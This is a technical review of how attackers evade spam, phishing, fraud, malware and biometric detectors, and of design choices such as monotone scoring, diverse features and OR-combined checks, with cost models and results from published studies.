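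Few other results can be compared with these. According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), only a few studies of attacks on fraud detectors exist, and confidentiality keeps researchers from sharing results. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) used data from a large Italian bank to confirm that criminals could hide frauds by imitating customers.

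### Removing, adding and rewording

An attacker who knows roughly what raises the score can remove it, as the spammer who deleted "Dear Friend" did. But further removals soon defeat the purpose of the attack. A phishing email needs some way to collect the password, and a thief who cuts a payment from €15,000 to €500 gives up most of the money.

Attackers can add harmless material without changing the parts that make the attack work. A year after Wittel and Wu's experiment with common words, Lowd and Meek counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past the two Hotmail filters (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*).

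| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without tests | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lists made without tests varied widely in how well they worked. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. The most common English words helped, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. The best lists contained words that were common in ordinary writing and rare in spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites Lowd and Meek as showing that adding random or common words doesn't work, which is fair for those two kinds of list but leaves out the third. Even with the third kind, the spammer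 needed some luck, because the collection of ordinary writing that gave the best list against one filter gave the worst against the other.

When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But it was much easier to fool if a spammer could test messages against it, because it gave a few words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek forced it to use smaller weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words to fool it, but still fewer than against naive Bayes.

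The remaining option is to replace a suspicious part with something equivalent, such as a synonym. Rewording every message used to take a person's time, but language models have made it nearly free. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) tests detectors on phishing emails that a language model had rephrased. Detection fell for every detector, and fell further when the language model had been given a few examples to follow.

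*SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, compares three ways of rewriting the same source messages: fairly free rewriting, synonym replacement, and rewriting by fixed rules. The choice of method changed the detectors' results significantly. Swapping one language model for another also changed every detector's results, but not all in the same direction, so an attacker who gets no feedback can't be sure that a rewrite helps. The review recommends that detectors look at what the attacker wants the reader to do, which has to stay the same whatever the wording.

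Attackers who get feedback can reword much more effectively. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), an automated attack swapped words in short emails, averaging 43 words, until the verdict changed. It changed between 5% and 20% of the words, and the accuracy of five classifiers fell from 47–89% to 8–27%. Another attack in the same study needed 138 to 326 tests per email, depending on the classifier. That is far fewer than Lowd and Meek's spammer used, but it produces a single altered email rather than a word list that works for a whole campaign. Cleaning up the text before classifying it partly restored accuracy, to 39–78% on the altered emails.

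### Detectors in which nothing lowers suspicion

Good words work because a weighted sum lets them cancel the evidence against a message. A designer can rule this out by building the detector so that no feature ever lowers the score. Such a detector is called monotone. If S is the set of features in a case and A is anything the attacker adds, then

score(S ∪ A) ≥ score(S)

A weighted sum has this property when none of its weights is negative. SpamAssassin lacks it only because its few tests for legitimate mail have negative weights.

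The features have to suit the rule too. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives the example of a program file, in which an attacker can hardly remove the readable text but can easily shrink the share of any one byte by adding others. Similarly, a spammer can lower the proportion of suspicious words in an email by making it longer, but their number stays the same, so a monotone filter would have to use the number.

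A detector whose score can only rise ignores signs of honesty. For example, a customer's ten-year history doesn't lower the score when they suddenly buy gift cards. Incer and colleagues built a malware detector on this principle, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports a 13% loss in detection over time. Allowing exceptions for features that attackers must pay to change can reduce the problem. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a detector of malicious accounts whose score may fall as the number of followers rises, because an attacker would have to spend money to gain followers.

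A design from November 2026 seems to avoid most of the loss. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes each Android app by a list of text strings, such as the permissions it requests, and a neural network turns each string into a row of numbers. Most detectors in effect add the rows together, which lets harmless strings cancel harmful ones. This design keeps only the largest number in each column, which an added string can raise but never lower. It then multiplies these maxima by positive weights and adds them up, so adding strings can never lower the score. Only the steps after the network have to be monotone, which leaves the network free to learn which strings matter.

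They trained the detector on apps from 2021, updated it monthly and tested it on apps from the 30 months to December 2024. Five kinds of attack inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one, and one of them used full access to the model. None made the detector miss a malicious app it had previously caught. The detector also matched the best existing ones when nobody was attacking.

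The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues leave out attackers who remove or disguise parts of an app, which is a reasonable simplification for malware because removing code tends to break the program. A spammer, however, can rewrite the whole message, so a monotone spam filter would stop spammers who add good words but not those who rewrite.

### Changing the numbers or changing the real thing

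Researchers can test evasion by editing the feature values that a model receives, or by editing the actual message, page or payment and letting the detector measure it again. Editing feature values is easier but can produce cases that could never exist, such as a web address with no characters or a payment larger than the total for its day. Carminati and colleagues tested standard methods of editing feature values, assuming a criminal inside the bank who could enter the values directly. The two most successful methods fooled the model they targeted 98% to 99% of the time, but only 16% of the cases they produced also fooled a different model. A criminal outside the bank controls little more than the amount and time of each transfer, and the bank's system computes the rest.

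Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, compared the two approaches on the same phishing website detectors. They built 18 detectors from two collections of sites, three learning methods and three sets of features: 35 about the web address, 22 about the page, or all 57. They ran 12 attacks on each detector and repeated everything 50 times. In the attacks that take the least effort, the phisher knows some of the features and edits the site accordingly, without testing it on the detector. In the most powerful attacks, an intruder inside the detector changes the feature values just before they reach the model.

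The low-effort attacks did modest damage to the better detectors. On one collection, editing both address and page cut the share of phishing sites that the random forest and the neural network caught from nearly 95% to about 80%. The simpler logistic regression fell from 86% to 36%. On the other collection, the random forest's detection rate did not measurably fall. Blind editing also backfired at times. One random forest that used only the web address caught 56% of the original sites but about 84% after the phisher had changed them. Changes to the page could not affect this detector, but it had missed nearly half of the original phishing sites.

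The intruder who could rewrite feature values defeated most of the detectors that used all 57 features, but that level of access is much harder to get. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the easy edits take seconds and a few lines of code, while earlier researchers needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to work out how a phishing detector inside a browser behaved. With thousands of new phishing sites a day, a small drop in detection from an easy attack may do more harm than a large drop from one that few phishers would attempt.

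*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) presents a newer detector that examines how the parts of a page fit together, and tests it on the altered pages from SpacePhish. The detector's accuracy fell measurably on one of the two sets but stayed well above that of earlier detectors, some of which had lost up to half their accuracy. The pages came from attacks on older detectors, though, so the result is weak evidence of how SpecularNet would do against a phisher who edits pages specifically to evade it.

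## The argument that diverse features raise the cost of evasion

A spammer who pads an email with good words, or rewrites it from scratch, changes only its content. The sending machine, the age of the account and the rate of sending stay as they were, and a detector that measures those too may still flag the email. This is the intuition behind the claim that diverse features make evasion expensive. Written out, the argument has four premises:

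1. A malicious case sets off features of several kinds.
2. Clearing one kind of feature is not enough for the case to pass. (To clear a feature is to change the case so that the feature no longer adds points.)
3. Work on one kind of feature does not clear another kind.
4. Attackers give up when the cost of evasion exceeds the gain.

If all four hold, an attacker has to make at least two kinds of change, and their combined cost makes some attacks no longer worthwhile.

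The scam message from the earlier example has reused wording (2 points, cost 1 to change), a data-centre address (1 point, cost 2), a link to a week-old domain (2 points, cost 4) and a new account (2 points, cost 8). It scores 7, and the detector flags messages that score 5 or more, so the scammer has to remove 3 points. The cheapest way is to change the wording and the address, for 3. Now the operator adds a behaviour feature that gives 2 points to any account that sends hundreds of messages in its first hour. Avoiding those points costs 5, because a scammer who sends slowly reaches fewer people before the operator suspends the account. The score rises to 9, so the scammer has to remove 5 points, and the cheapest way is to change the wording, the address and the domain, for 7.

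A scammer who earns 5 from each message that arrives would have paid 3 but will not pay 7. One who earns 2 was not disguising the messages in the first place, and one who earns 20 will carry on. When a new feature raises the cost of evasion from c₁ to c₂, it makes evasion unprofitable only for attacks whose gain g lies in between:

c₁ < g ≤ c₂

If no attack has a gain in that range, the feature deters nobody. Getting past all five features costs 20, so no combination of them can deter a scammer who earns more than 20 per message. The argument therefore supports only the claim that some attacks become unprofitable, and those attacks may reappear at a service with weaker defenses.

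### An early version from network security

Littlewood and Strigini, who study software reliability, discussed a standard objection to duplicate defences in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004). An attacker who can beat one defence will have no trouble beating a second copy, so the copies have to differ in some way that matters to the attacker. If every server has its own well-chosen password, the effort of breaking into all of them grows in proportion to their number, but if they share a back door, it takes little more effort than breaking into one. Littlewood and Strigini noted that many papers recommended diversity and none explained how to measure what it achieved.

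Perdisci, Gu and Lee described a diverse detector for attacks on web servers in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (2006). It learned what normal requests look like and flagged anything unusual. An earlier detector, PAYL, had done this by counting how often each byte, or each pair of neighbouring bytes, occurred. Other researchers had evaded PAYL by re-encoding an attack until its byte counts looked normal. Perdisci and colleagues trained 11 classifiers, one on neighbouring pairs of bytes and the others on pairs separated by one to ten bytes. The detector flagged a packet when most of the 11 classified it as abnormal.

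Their version of PAYL that counted pairs missed the re-encoded attack even at a setting that flagged 11% of normal traffic. The 11 classifiers together caught it, along with the 17 other attacks in the test, while flagging less than 0.5% of normal traffic. An attacker had to imitate several models of normal traffic at once, which Perdisci and colleagues called "intuitively harder than evading just one model".

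The test shows that a disguise made for one detector can fail against another, but it gives little evidence of how hard a new disguise would be to make, because nobody built one for the 11 classifiers. One of the single classifiers also caught all 18 attacks, with only about 0.1% false positives, and the researchers still expected an attacker to get past it easily. For the combination, they estimated that an attacker, who needs to fool only six of the 11, would choose the six with the shortest gaps and have to imitate normal traffic in runs of seven bytes, where PAYL had required two. That may well be much harder. But all 11 classifiers looked at the content of the packet, so the experiment had only one kind of feature.

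### A model in which every point has a price

Three years later, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, pointed out that the case for combining detectors to resist evasion still consisted of intuition and a few experiments, and offered a formal model. They started from the game of Dalvi and colleagues, in which a spammer disguises a message only if the disguise costs less than it brings in. The detector adds up the scores s₁ to s_N from N tests and flags the message if the sum reaches a threshold t. The cost of a disguise is the total change in the scores:

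W(x, x′) = Σᵢ |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(x′)|

Removing one point therefore costs one unit, whichever test the point came from. The cheapest way past the detector costs the amount by which the message exceeds the threshold:

evasion cost = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) − t

Suppose a message scores 8, the threshold is 5, and each point costs the spammer 1 to remove. Disguising the message then costs 3. If the designers add a test that gives it 2 more points, and leave the threshold and the old scores alone, disguising it costs 5. A spammer who gains 4 from each delivered message would have disguised this one before the new test but not after.

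The new test can also catch messages that were already disguised to pass the filter. A spammer who changes a message only as much as necessary leaves its score just below the threshold, where almost any extra points put it back over. Spammers can guard against this by lowering the score a point or two more than they need to, which makes the protection from each new test smaller and harder to rely on than the model implies.

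This model does not distinguish between kinds of feature. Two points for a suspicious phrase cost as much to remove as two points for a new account, so 20 more tests of wording could raise the cost as much as a first test of behaviour. The model supports the claim that more points raise the cost. Extending that claim to diversity requires a further assumption, either that different kinds of points cost different amounts to remove or that a single change can remove many points of the same kind.

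### Adding tests to SpamAssassin

Biggio and colleagues tried the model on SpamAssassin 3.2.4 and TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 real emails that one mail server received between April and July 2007, two thirds of them spam. They trained the word filter on the first 10,000 emails and tested on the other 65,419. Of SpamAssassin's tests, 619 matched at least one email, and the researchers added these to the filter in six groups, the first of 119 and the rest of 100 each.

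The simulated spammer gained either 1 or 5 units for each spam that got through. Lowering a spam's score by one point cost one unit, so disguising it was worthwhile only if it scored below about 6 when the gain was 1, or below about 10 when the gain was 5. The filter gained 1 unit for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each missed spam and lost 10 for each flagged honest email.

When the spammer did nothing, the filter improved with each new group of tests except the one that raised the total from 419 to 519. When the spammer disguised every message worth disguising, the filter did worse but still improved as tests were added. The benefit of disguise to the spammer tended to shrink as more of the spam scored too far above the threshold to be worth disguising. In another scenario, the spammer used disguises made for the previous set of tests. From the fourth group onwards, this spammer did worse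 than one who used no disguises, because it had paid for disguises that no longer worked.

These results fit the model well partly because the experiment built in many of the model's assumptions. The researchers changed the scores directly instead of rewriting any spam. They assumed that a spammer could switch off any test, at a cost of one unit per point. They say that this favours the spammer, which is true for tests such as blocklist lookups that a sender cannot switch off by editing. For wording, the uniform cost works against the spammer, because one evening's rewriting might remove ten points.

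The tests were also not grouped by kind of feature. SpamAssassin's documentation did not give the date of each test, so the researchers could not add them in historical order. Instead, they put the word filter's tests in the first group and added the rest alphabetically. One group did not help, which shows that 100 extra tests may contribute nothing if they match the wrong mail. But the experiment cannot show whether adding a new kind of test would have worked better than adding more tests of the same kind.

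The experiment probably also overstates the effect of adding tests. A perceptron sets the points for all of SpamAssassin's tests together, according to Apache's *How are the scores assigned*. The 119 tests in the first group therefore had points suited to a filter with hundreds of others, and the threshold of 5 was too high for them. A developer with only those 119 tests would have given them more points.

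### Moving the threshold

The threshold stayed at 5 throughout that experiment, but operators often have to change theirs because a new feature also adds points to honest cases.

Suppose a small business opens an account to tell its customers about its new website. It scores 4 for having a new account and linking to a week-old domain, so it passes. The new behaviour feature adds 2 points for writing to hundreds of customers in its first hour, and the total of 6 gets it flagged. To spare such businesses without changing the points, the operator has to raise the threshold to 7.

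| Threshold | What the scammer changes | Evasion cost | The new business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wording, address, domain | 7 | Flagged |
| 6 | Wording, domain | 5 | Flagged |
| 7 | Wording, address | 3 | Passes |

With the threshold at 7, the scammer's cost is 3 again, as it was before the operator added the feature, so the detector is no harder to evade. In the model of Biggio and colleagues, the cost is the score minus the threshold, and both have risen by 2 points. A new feature raises the cost of evasion only to the extent that the points it adds to malicious cases exceed the rise in the threshold needed to protect honest ones. For the same reason, an internet provider that follows the advice of SpamAssassin's developers and flags mail at 8 or 10, instead of the default 5, lowers the cost of disguising each message it still catches by 3 or 5 points.

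Refitting the points can have the same effect as raising the threshold, even if the threshold stays the same. Multiplying every score by 5/7 and flagging at 5 gives the same verdicts as keeping the old scores and flagging at 7. A good refit does better than uniform scaling because it takes points mainly from features that honest cases also have. But a developer who adds tests and then refits to keep false positives down still loses some of the increase in the cost of evasion.

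The threshold also decides whether clearing one kind of feature is enough. If S is the total score, S_k the points that come from kind k, and T the threshold, then clearing one kind fails to get the case past the detector when

S − S_k ≥ T for every kind k

The scam message has two infrastructure features, the address and the domain, worth 3 points together. Before the behaviour feature was added, clearing both would have left 4 points, and the message would have passed. This would have cost the scammer 6, and there was a cheaper way to evade. With the behaviour feature and a threshold of 5, clearing both leaves 6 points and the message fails. If the threshold rises to 7, clearing both is enough again. So whether this premise holds for a set of features can depend on the threshold, which an operator may raise in response to customer complaints.

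### When one kind outweighs the rest

Biometric systems, which recognise people by physical traits, give the clearest evidence that a score combining several kinds of source can depend on one of them. Designers had argued that checking both face and fingerprint is safer because an impostor has to fake both. *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, by Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, describes this as a common belief supported only by intuition.

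The researchers combined the face and fingerprint scores of 517 people using the likelihood ratio rule. For each trait, the rule divides how often genuine users get a given score by how often impostors get it, then multiplies the two ratios. When nobody is faking a trait and the score distributions are known, no other rule rejects fewer genuine users for the same number of accepted impostors.

They then simulated an impostor with a fake fingerprint and an undisguised face. They rated the fake's quality from 0, where it scores like a stranger's finger, to 1, where it scores like the real one. One of the systems normally accepted 1% of impostors, but it accepted more than half of those with a poor fake, of quality just above 0.15. Faking only the face raised acceptance less, though acceptance still passed 10% if the fake was good enough.

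The difference comes from how well each trait separates genuine users from impostors. Their fingerprint scores hardly overlapped, so the rule rightly gave a good fingerprint a lot of weight, and the mismatch of a stranger's face could not outweigh it. In the formula above, the fingerprint's share of the total was larger than the margin. This is a problem for detectors fitted to past data, because fitting gives the most weight to whatever has separated the cases best, and an attacker who can fake that one kind of feature may not need to fake the others.

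Other biometric studies mostly agree. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) found that the system accepted far more impostors when either the face or the fingerprint was fake, and added that a combined system gives an intruder more points to attack. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) used real fakes and confirmed that attacking one trait can work, but found that simulations that assume a perfect copy can exaggerate the danger. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) reports that combined systems were generally more robust than single ones, though not always. Adding a second trait probably helps on average, but by much less than the doubled effort that the argument promises.

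### Adding up the scores or letting any check flag the case

A designer can keep a strong kind of feature from outweighing the others by running separate checks, each with its own threshold, instead of adding the scores. The detector then applies an OR rule, flagging a case if any one check flags it. For example, Snort, an open-source program that looks for attacks in network traffic, flags a packet that matches any of its rules.

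Under OR, an attacker has to clear every check that flags the case. If c_m is the cheapest way to clear check m, and no change clears two checks at once, then

evasion cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M

Here is the scam message again, with its five features divided among three checks.

| Check | Points | Flags at | Cheapest change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and domain | 4 | 3 | New wording | 1 |
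| Account and address | 3 | 3 | Clean address | 2 |
| Behaviour | 2 | 2 | Send slowly | 5 |
| Total | | | | 8 |

Evasion costs 8, compared with 7 for the sum with a threshold of 5. Most of that cost comes from the behaviour check, which the scammer could ignore under the sum and now has to pass. But the same check flags the new business with the new website. If the operator drops the check for that reason, the cost falls to 3, as it did when the operator raised the threshold of the sum. The second check flags any new customer who connects through a data centre, as many VPN users do, even though that customer scores only 3 in total and would have passed under the sum. If the operator let each of the five features flag a message by itself, the cost would reach its maximum of 20, but the filter would block every new account.

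The accuracy lost by using OR in practice depends on the mail. In their second experiment, Biggio and colleagues compared the two designs on the TREC 2007 emails, using 549 SpamAssassin tests. One design combined all the tests in a single weighted sum. The other divided them at random among two or ten smaller weighted sums, added the word filter as a separate check, and combined the results with OR. Because any one check could now flag a legitimate email, they penalised false positives ten times as heavily when training the smaller sums.

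Then they let a simulated spammer switch off tests. When the spammer could switch off just one, the single sum missed about 70% of spam, while the OR designs missed between 35% and 45%. Without an attack, the single sum did two to three times better on a measure that counted a false positive as 100 times as bad as a missed spam.

A companion paper by the same team, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, reports a similar experiment and gives the average number of tests a spammer had to switch off.

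| Design | Honest mail flagged | Spam missed without an attack | Tests to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum | 0.61% | 3.6% | 1.37 |
| Three checks joined by OR | 0.62% | 5.2% | 3.01 |
| Ten checks joined by OR | 0.97% | 5.7% | 3.25 |

Using three checks more than doubled the number of tests a spammer had to switch off to evade the filter. The filter flagged almost no extra legitimate emails but missed somewhat more spam, which is a reasonable trade-off when it is under attack. Going from three checks to ten raised the number of tests to switch off by only about 0.25, which is about as much as the results varied between runs, and the filter flagged 50% more legitimate emails.

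The figure for the single sum is surprisingly low, given that the average spam in this collection matched nearly six tests, not counting those of the word filter, while honest emails matched hardly any. So the premise that malicious cases set off several features seems to hold for this mail, at least if one counts individual tests rather than kinds of test. Yet switching off one or two tests was usually enough to evade the single sum. This is probably because the word filter was much better than the other tests at identifying spam, so the single sum relied on it as the biometric systems relied on the fingerprint. Under OR, a spammer who gets past the word filter must still get past the other tests.

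However, the count of three may overstate the effort needed to evade the OR designs. The researchers assumed that every test takes the same effort to switch off, which they acknowledge may not be true in practice. They also divided the tests among the checks at random, though they suggested that a designer should consider the kinds of feature when dividing them. A random division puts some tests of wording in every check, so a spammer may clear part of each check by rewriting the text once. Dividing the tests by kind of feature would make that harder, but the experiment did not include this.

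If a detector flags everything that any of its checks flags, adding a check can only increase the share of attacks it catches, as Littlewood and Strigini point out for intrusion detectors, but each check brings its own false alarms and running costs. Littlewood and Strigini warn against just choosing the two best detectors, because both may miss the same attacks, and a weaker detector that misses different attacks can be a better addition to the best one.

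## More features and more kinds of feature

A designer who wants a more diverse detector can add features, spread the points more evenly over the existing features, or bring in features from a new source. All three are called diversity, but they affect an attacker's costs differently.

With the original four features, the scam message scored 7 and cost 3 to disguise. If the operator adds a second test of wording, worth 2 points, the message scores 9 and the scammer has to remove 5 points instead of 3. The disguise still costs 3, because one rewrite clears both wording tests, removing 4 points, and a clean address removes the fifth. The behaviour feature was also worth 2 points, but it raised the cost to 7 because none of the changes the scammer was already making would clear it.

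Extra features of one kind help when the attacker has to evade them one at a time. Spreading the points evenly across features helps for a similar reason. Suppose a spam message matches ten features worth 10 points in total, and the filter flags any message that scores 5 or more. If each feature is worth 1 point, the spammer has to evade six of them. If one feature is worth 6 points and the other nine share the remaining 4, the spammer only has to evade that one.

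### How an extra feature can help the attacker

A new feature that adds points to a malicious case can't make that case easier to disguise if the old points and the threshold stay the same. Any set of changes that gets the case past the new detector would also have got it past the old one, where it started with a lower score.

A feature that takes points off can lower the evasion cost, because the old disguises all still work and the scammer gains a new one. Suppose the operator of the original four-feature detector takes 3 points off for a verified phone number, which the scammer can get for 2. The phone number alone lowers the message's score from 7 to 4, so the evasion cost falls from 3 to 2. Good words work in the same way. Herzog and colleagues cite an attack on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, in which inserted content cut the scores from nearly 100% to a median of about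 33%.

Unless the designer forbids it, a learning program gives some features positive weights and others negative ones. A longer list of words therefore makes it harder for a spammer to remove every word that counts against a message, but easier to offset those words by adding ones that count in its favor.

A short feature list has its own weakness because the detector ignores everything not on it. An early neural network for detecting Android malware used all 545,333 text strings its developers extracted, while many later detectors keep only 10,000. In the apps that Herzog and colleagues studied, a list of 10,000 covered a median of 28% of an app's strings. An attacker who can move something suspicious into strings that are not on the list hides it from the detector.

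### Filters that use fewer words

Developers usually trim the list of features, because a model with many features and few examples can learn chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik tested how trimming affects spam filters once spammers respond, in their 2014 paper *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. Using emails from the energy company Enron, they ranked 3,000 words by how much their frequency differed between spam and honest mail, then trained filters on between 5 and 1,000 of the top-ranked words. The filters were naive Bayes, a neural network and two versions of the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. A simulated spammer then edited each spam email, with limits on the number of edits and test messages.

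Without the spammer, the error fell as the word list grew until it reached a minimum, where a developer would normally stop adding words. With the spammer, that minimum tended to come at a longer list for all four classifiers. A filter that checks only a few words leaves the spammer many others that serve the same purpose.

Li and Vorobeychik use the term cross-substitution for replacing a word with an equivalent one to evade a filter. If "money" is on the filter's list and "cash" is not, the spammer writes "cash". The spammer can also misspell a listed word, writing "claerance" for "clearance". Lowd and Meek's cost formula counts every feature that changes, so it can count a swap between two listed words twice. Li and Vorobeychik's formula assigns no cost to swaps between equivalent words, which greatly reduced the cost of attacks on the Enron data. The reduction grew with the number of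 words that counted as equivalent. Assigning no cost to these swaps probably understates the real cost somewhat, since a message full of misspellings persuades fewer readers.

Their simple remedy is to treat all the equivalents as one feature. The filter checks whether the message contains any word in the group, such as "money", so swapping one word in the group for another doesn't change the feature. On the Enron mail this often did significantly better than two methods designed to resist adversaries. On a second set of mail, Ling-spam, it did relatively poorly, though even an ordinary support vector machine made few errors there. Grouping also loses information. For example, a rule that treats words as equivalent when they differ by two letters would put "cash" in the same group as "wish".

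Li and Vorobeychik also trained a filter against simulated spammers, refitting it each time the spammers responded. This filter did better than the alternatives on both sets of mail and on a set of internet advertisements. It used more words when the spammers were allowed more test messages. However, the spammers in the final test followed the same procedure as those in training, which favours this method.

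### People rewriting spam

Simulated spammers may not behave like human ones. For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) paid 265 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to get spam and phishing emails past a filter. The participants completed 482 tasks. In each, they had 20 attempts to rewrite an email so that it passed while staying close to the original, and they learned after every attempt whether it had passed. They earned $1 to $5 per task, depending on their best score.

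The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words as features. The ten original emails differed in coverage, the share of their words that were among those 500, and emails with higher coverage were harder to get past the filter. In a regression on the attempts, ten percentage points more coverage slightly more than doubled the odds that the filter caught an attempt.

Ke and colleagues take this as evidence that trimming features makes evasion easier, but they did not assign coverage at random. Every task used the same 500 words, so coverage differed only because some emails happened to contain more of them. Participants received their emails at random, so better writers couldn't choose easier ones, but the emails may also have differed in length, subject or how blatant they were. With only ten emails, even thousands of attempts can't reliably separate the effect of coverage from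 those differences. A cleaner test would give different people the same email and vary the length of the filter's list.

Scores were also lower for emails with high coverage, but the scoring method may have produced part of that result. It counted changes to words on the filter's list, so an email full of listed words lost more points for the same amount of rewriting. The regression avoids this problem because it uses only whether the filter caught the attempt.

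Synonyms made up less than 3% of participants' edits, while substitutions of one or two characters made up more than 45%. Some of these substitutions were accidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two, but over 22% of the two-character substitutions produced a string not in the dictionary. Participants seem to have found misspelling the easiest way to keep a word from matching the filter's list. A developer who groups equivalent words should therefore start with spelling variants.

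### Random errors in the filter's answers

Ke and colleagues did assign one treatment at random. For some tasks, they reversed 10% of the filter's verdicts without telling the participants. The average score, adjusted for the difficulty of each email, fell from 26.9 to 20.3, and the share of attempts the filter caught rose from 77% to 82%. After a reversed verdict, the odds that the next attempt would fail were more than 20 times as high. Each earlier reversal also raised the odds of failure by about half, so wrong verdicts kept misleading participants.

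This is good evidence that random errors confuse someone who is learning a filter by hand. But reversing a tenth of the filter's verdicts would lower its accuracy from about 91% to about 83%. It would also flag roughly one in ten of the honest emails that the filter had judged correctly, whereas SpamAssassin's developers aim to flag only one honest email in 2,500.

Reversed verdicts also let through undisguised spam. If the filter decides at random on each submission whether to reverse its verdict, a participant who submitted the original email 15 times unchanged had about a 79% chance of getting it through at least once, with a perfect score. Participants had no reason to try this, but a spammer who sends thousands of copies would get a tenth of them through without any extra effort. Ke and colleagues accept that a designer has to weigh the lost accuracy against the gain, and for bulk mail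 the loss looks too large.

### Spreading the weight

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier on the assumption that someone will delete its most useful features. For each training email, the method removes the K features that contribute most to the right answer, and fits the weights to classify the email correctly without them, as far as possible. The scam message, for example, stays flagged if it loses its strongest feature, since 7 − 2 = 5, but passes if it loses its two strongest. Training with K = 2 would adjust the weights to try to keep the message flagged even without those two.

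The tests used two email collections, one with 57 features and one with 185, and only 50 training emails each time. On the smaller feature set, the method made fewer errors than a support vector machine even when no features were missing. On the larger one, it did better until about 20 features were missing, and beyond that neither method beat guessing the more common class. The deletions appear to have been random, so the results are better evidence of robustness to missing data than of robustness to a spammer who knows which features to delete.

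Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading the weights across features directly. One of their methods trains many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages the weights. The strongest feature is missing from many of the subsets, so the classifiers trained on those subsets must rely on other features.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested this idea on the TREC 2007 emails. They measured how evenly the weights are spread with

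E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

where n is the number of features and F(k) is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that the k heaviest features hold. E is 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when one feature has all the weight. In the example with ten features, it is 1 for the even version and 0.44 for the version with one 6-point feature.

The table compares four ways of setting the points for 549 SpamAssassin tests. The last column gives the average share of spam caught at false positive rates from 0 to 10%.

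| Who or what set the points | Evenness E | Spam caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's developers | 0.60 | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 98.4% |
| One support vector machine | 0.15 | 98.3% |
| Average of 20 support vector machines, each using 30% of the tests | 0.43 | 96.8% |

The developers adjust the fitted points by hand, and the adjusted points were far more even than any that a learning program produced by itself. They were also much harder to evade than either single classifier when the simulated spammer knew all the weights and switched off the most useful tests. Against large attacks of this type, averages over random subsets did as well as the developers' points. Both gave up about one percentage point of detection. But when the spammer switched tests at random, the single classifiers held up better than the developers' points, so even weights mainly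 protect against attackers who know which features matter.

In a separate test of word filters with 20,000 words, a spammer who knew the weights could cut the average detection rate of logistic regression to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words. A spammer with partly wrong information had to change more than 60, and one who chose words at random had to change more than 400.

Later evidence goes against using evenness as a measure of security. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between the evenness of a filter's weights and the average number of words a spammer had to change to get past it. They suggest that this is because evenness ignores the data. Even weights are of little use if most of them belong to words that spam seldom contains, or if most spam scores barely above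 the threshold. This result and that of Biggio and colleagues can both be right, because Biggio and colleagues compared ways of training on the same data, where a more even set of weights was usually also a better one.

Neither measure accounts for what each feature costs to change, and those costs can reverse the advice. In the scam example, suppose the operator makes the new account worth 4 points and each of the other three features worth 1. The total is still 7, and the weights are less even than before. But the scammer now has to change either the account, which costs 8, or all three of the others, which costs 7, so the evasion cost rises from 3 to 7. Even weights make sense when the features cost about the same to change, as the words in an email roughly do. When costs differ, a detector is harder to evade if more of the weight is on the expensive features. This hurts honest newcomers,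 because the small business with a new account and a week-old domain would now score 5 and the detector would flag it.

### Choosing features for security

Zhang and colleagues built security into the choice of features itself. Their method looks for the set of features θ that maximises

G(θ) + λ × S(θ)

where G is accuracy without an attack, S is the average number of changes an attacker needs, and λ sets how much security counts. The method builds the set one feature at a time, simulating attacks on every candidate. It needs far more computation than ordinary selection, but a developer only has to run it when choosing the features.

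On the TREC 2007 mail, they chose sets of 100 to 400 words from 500 candidates. The sets chosen for security caught about as much spam as ordinary sets when nobody was attacking, and significantly more under every strength of attack. But a spammer who practised on a substitute filter and knew which words the real one used could still get through almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

They repeated the experiment on malicious PDF files, where the features were counts of 114 keywords and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. The method did better than ordinary feature selection in most cases, although the results varied widely and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the whole model. It mainly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts, which is also why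 monotone detectors work.

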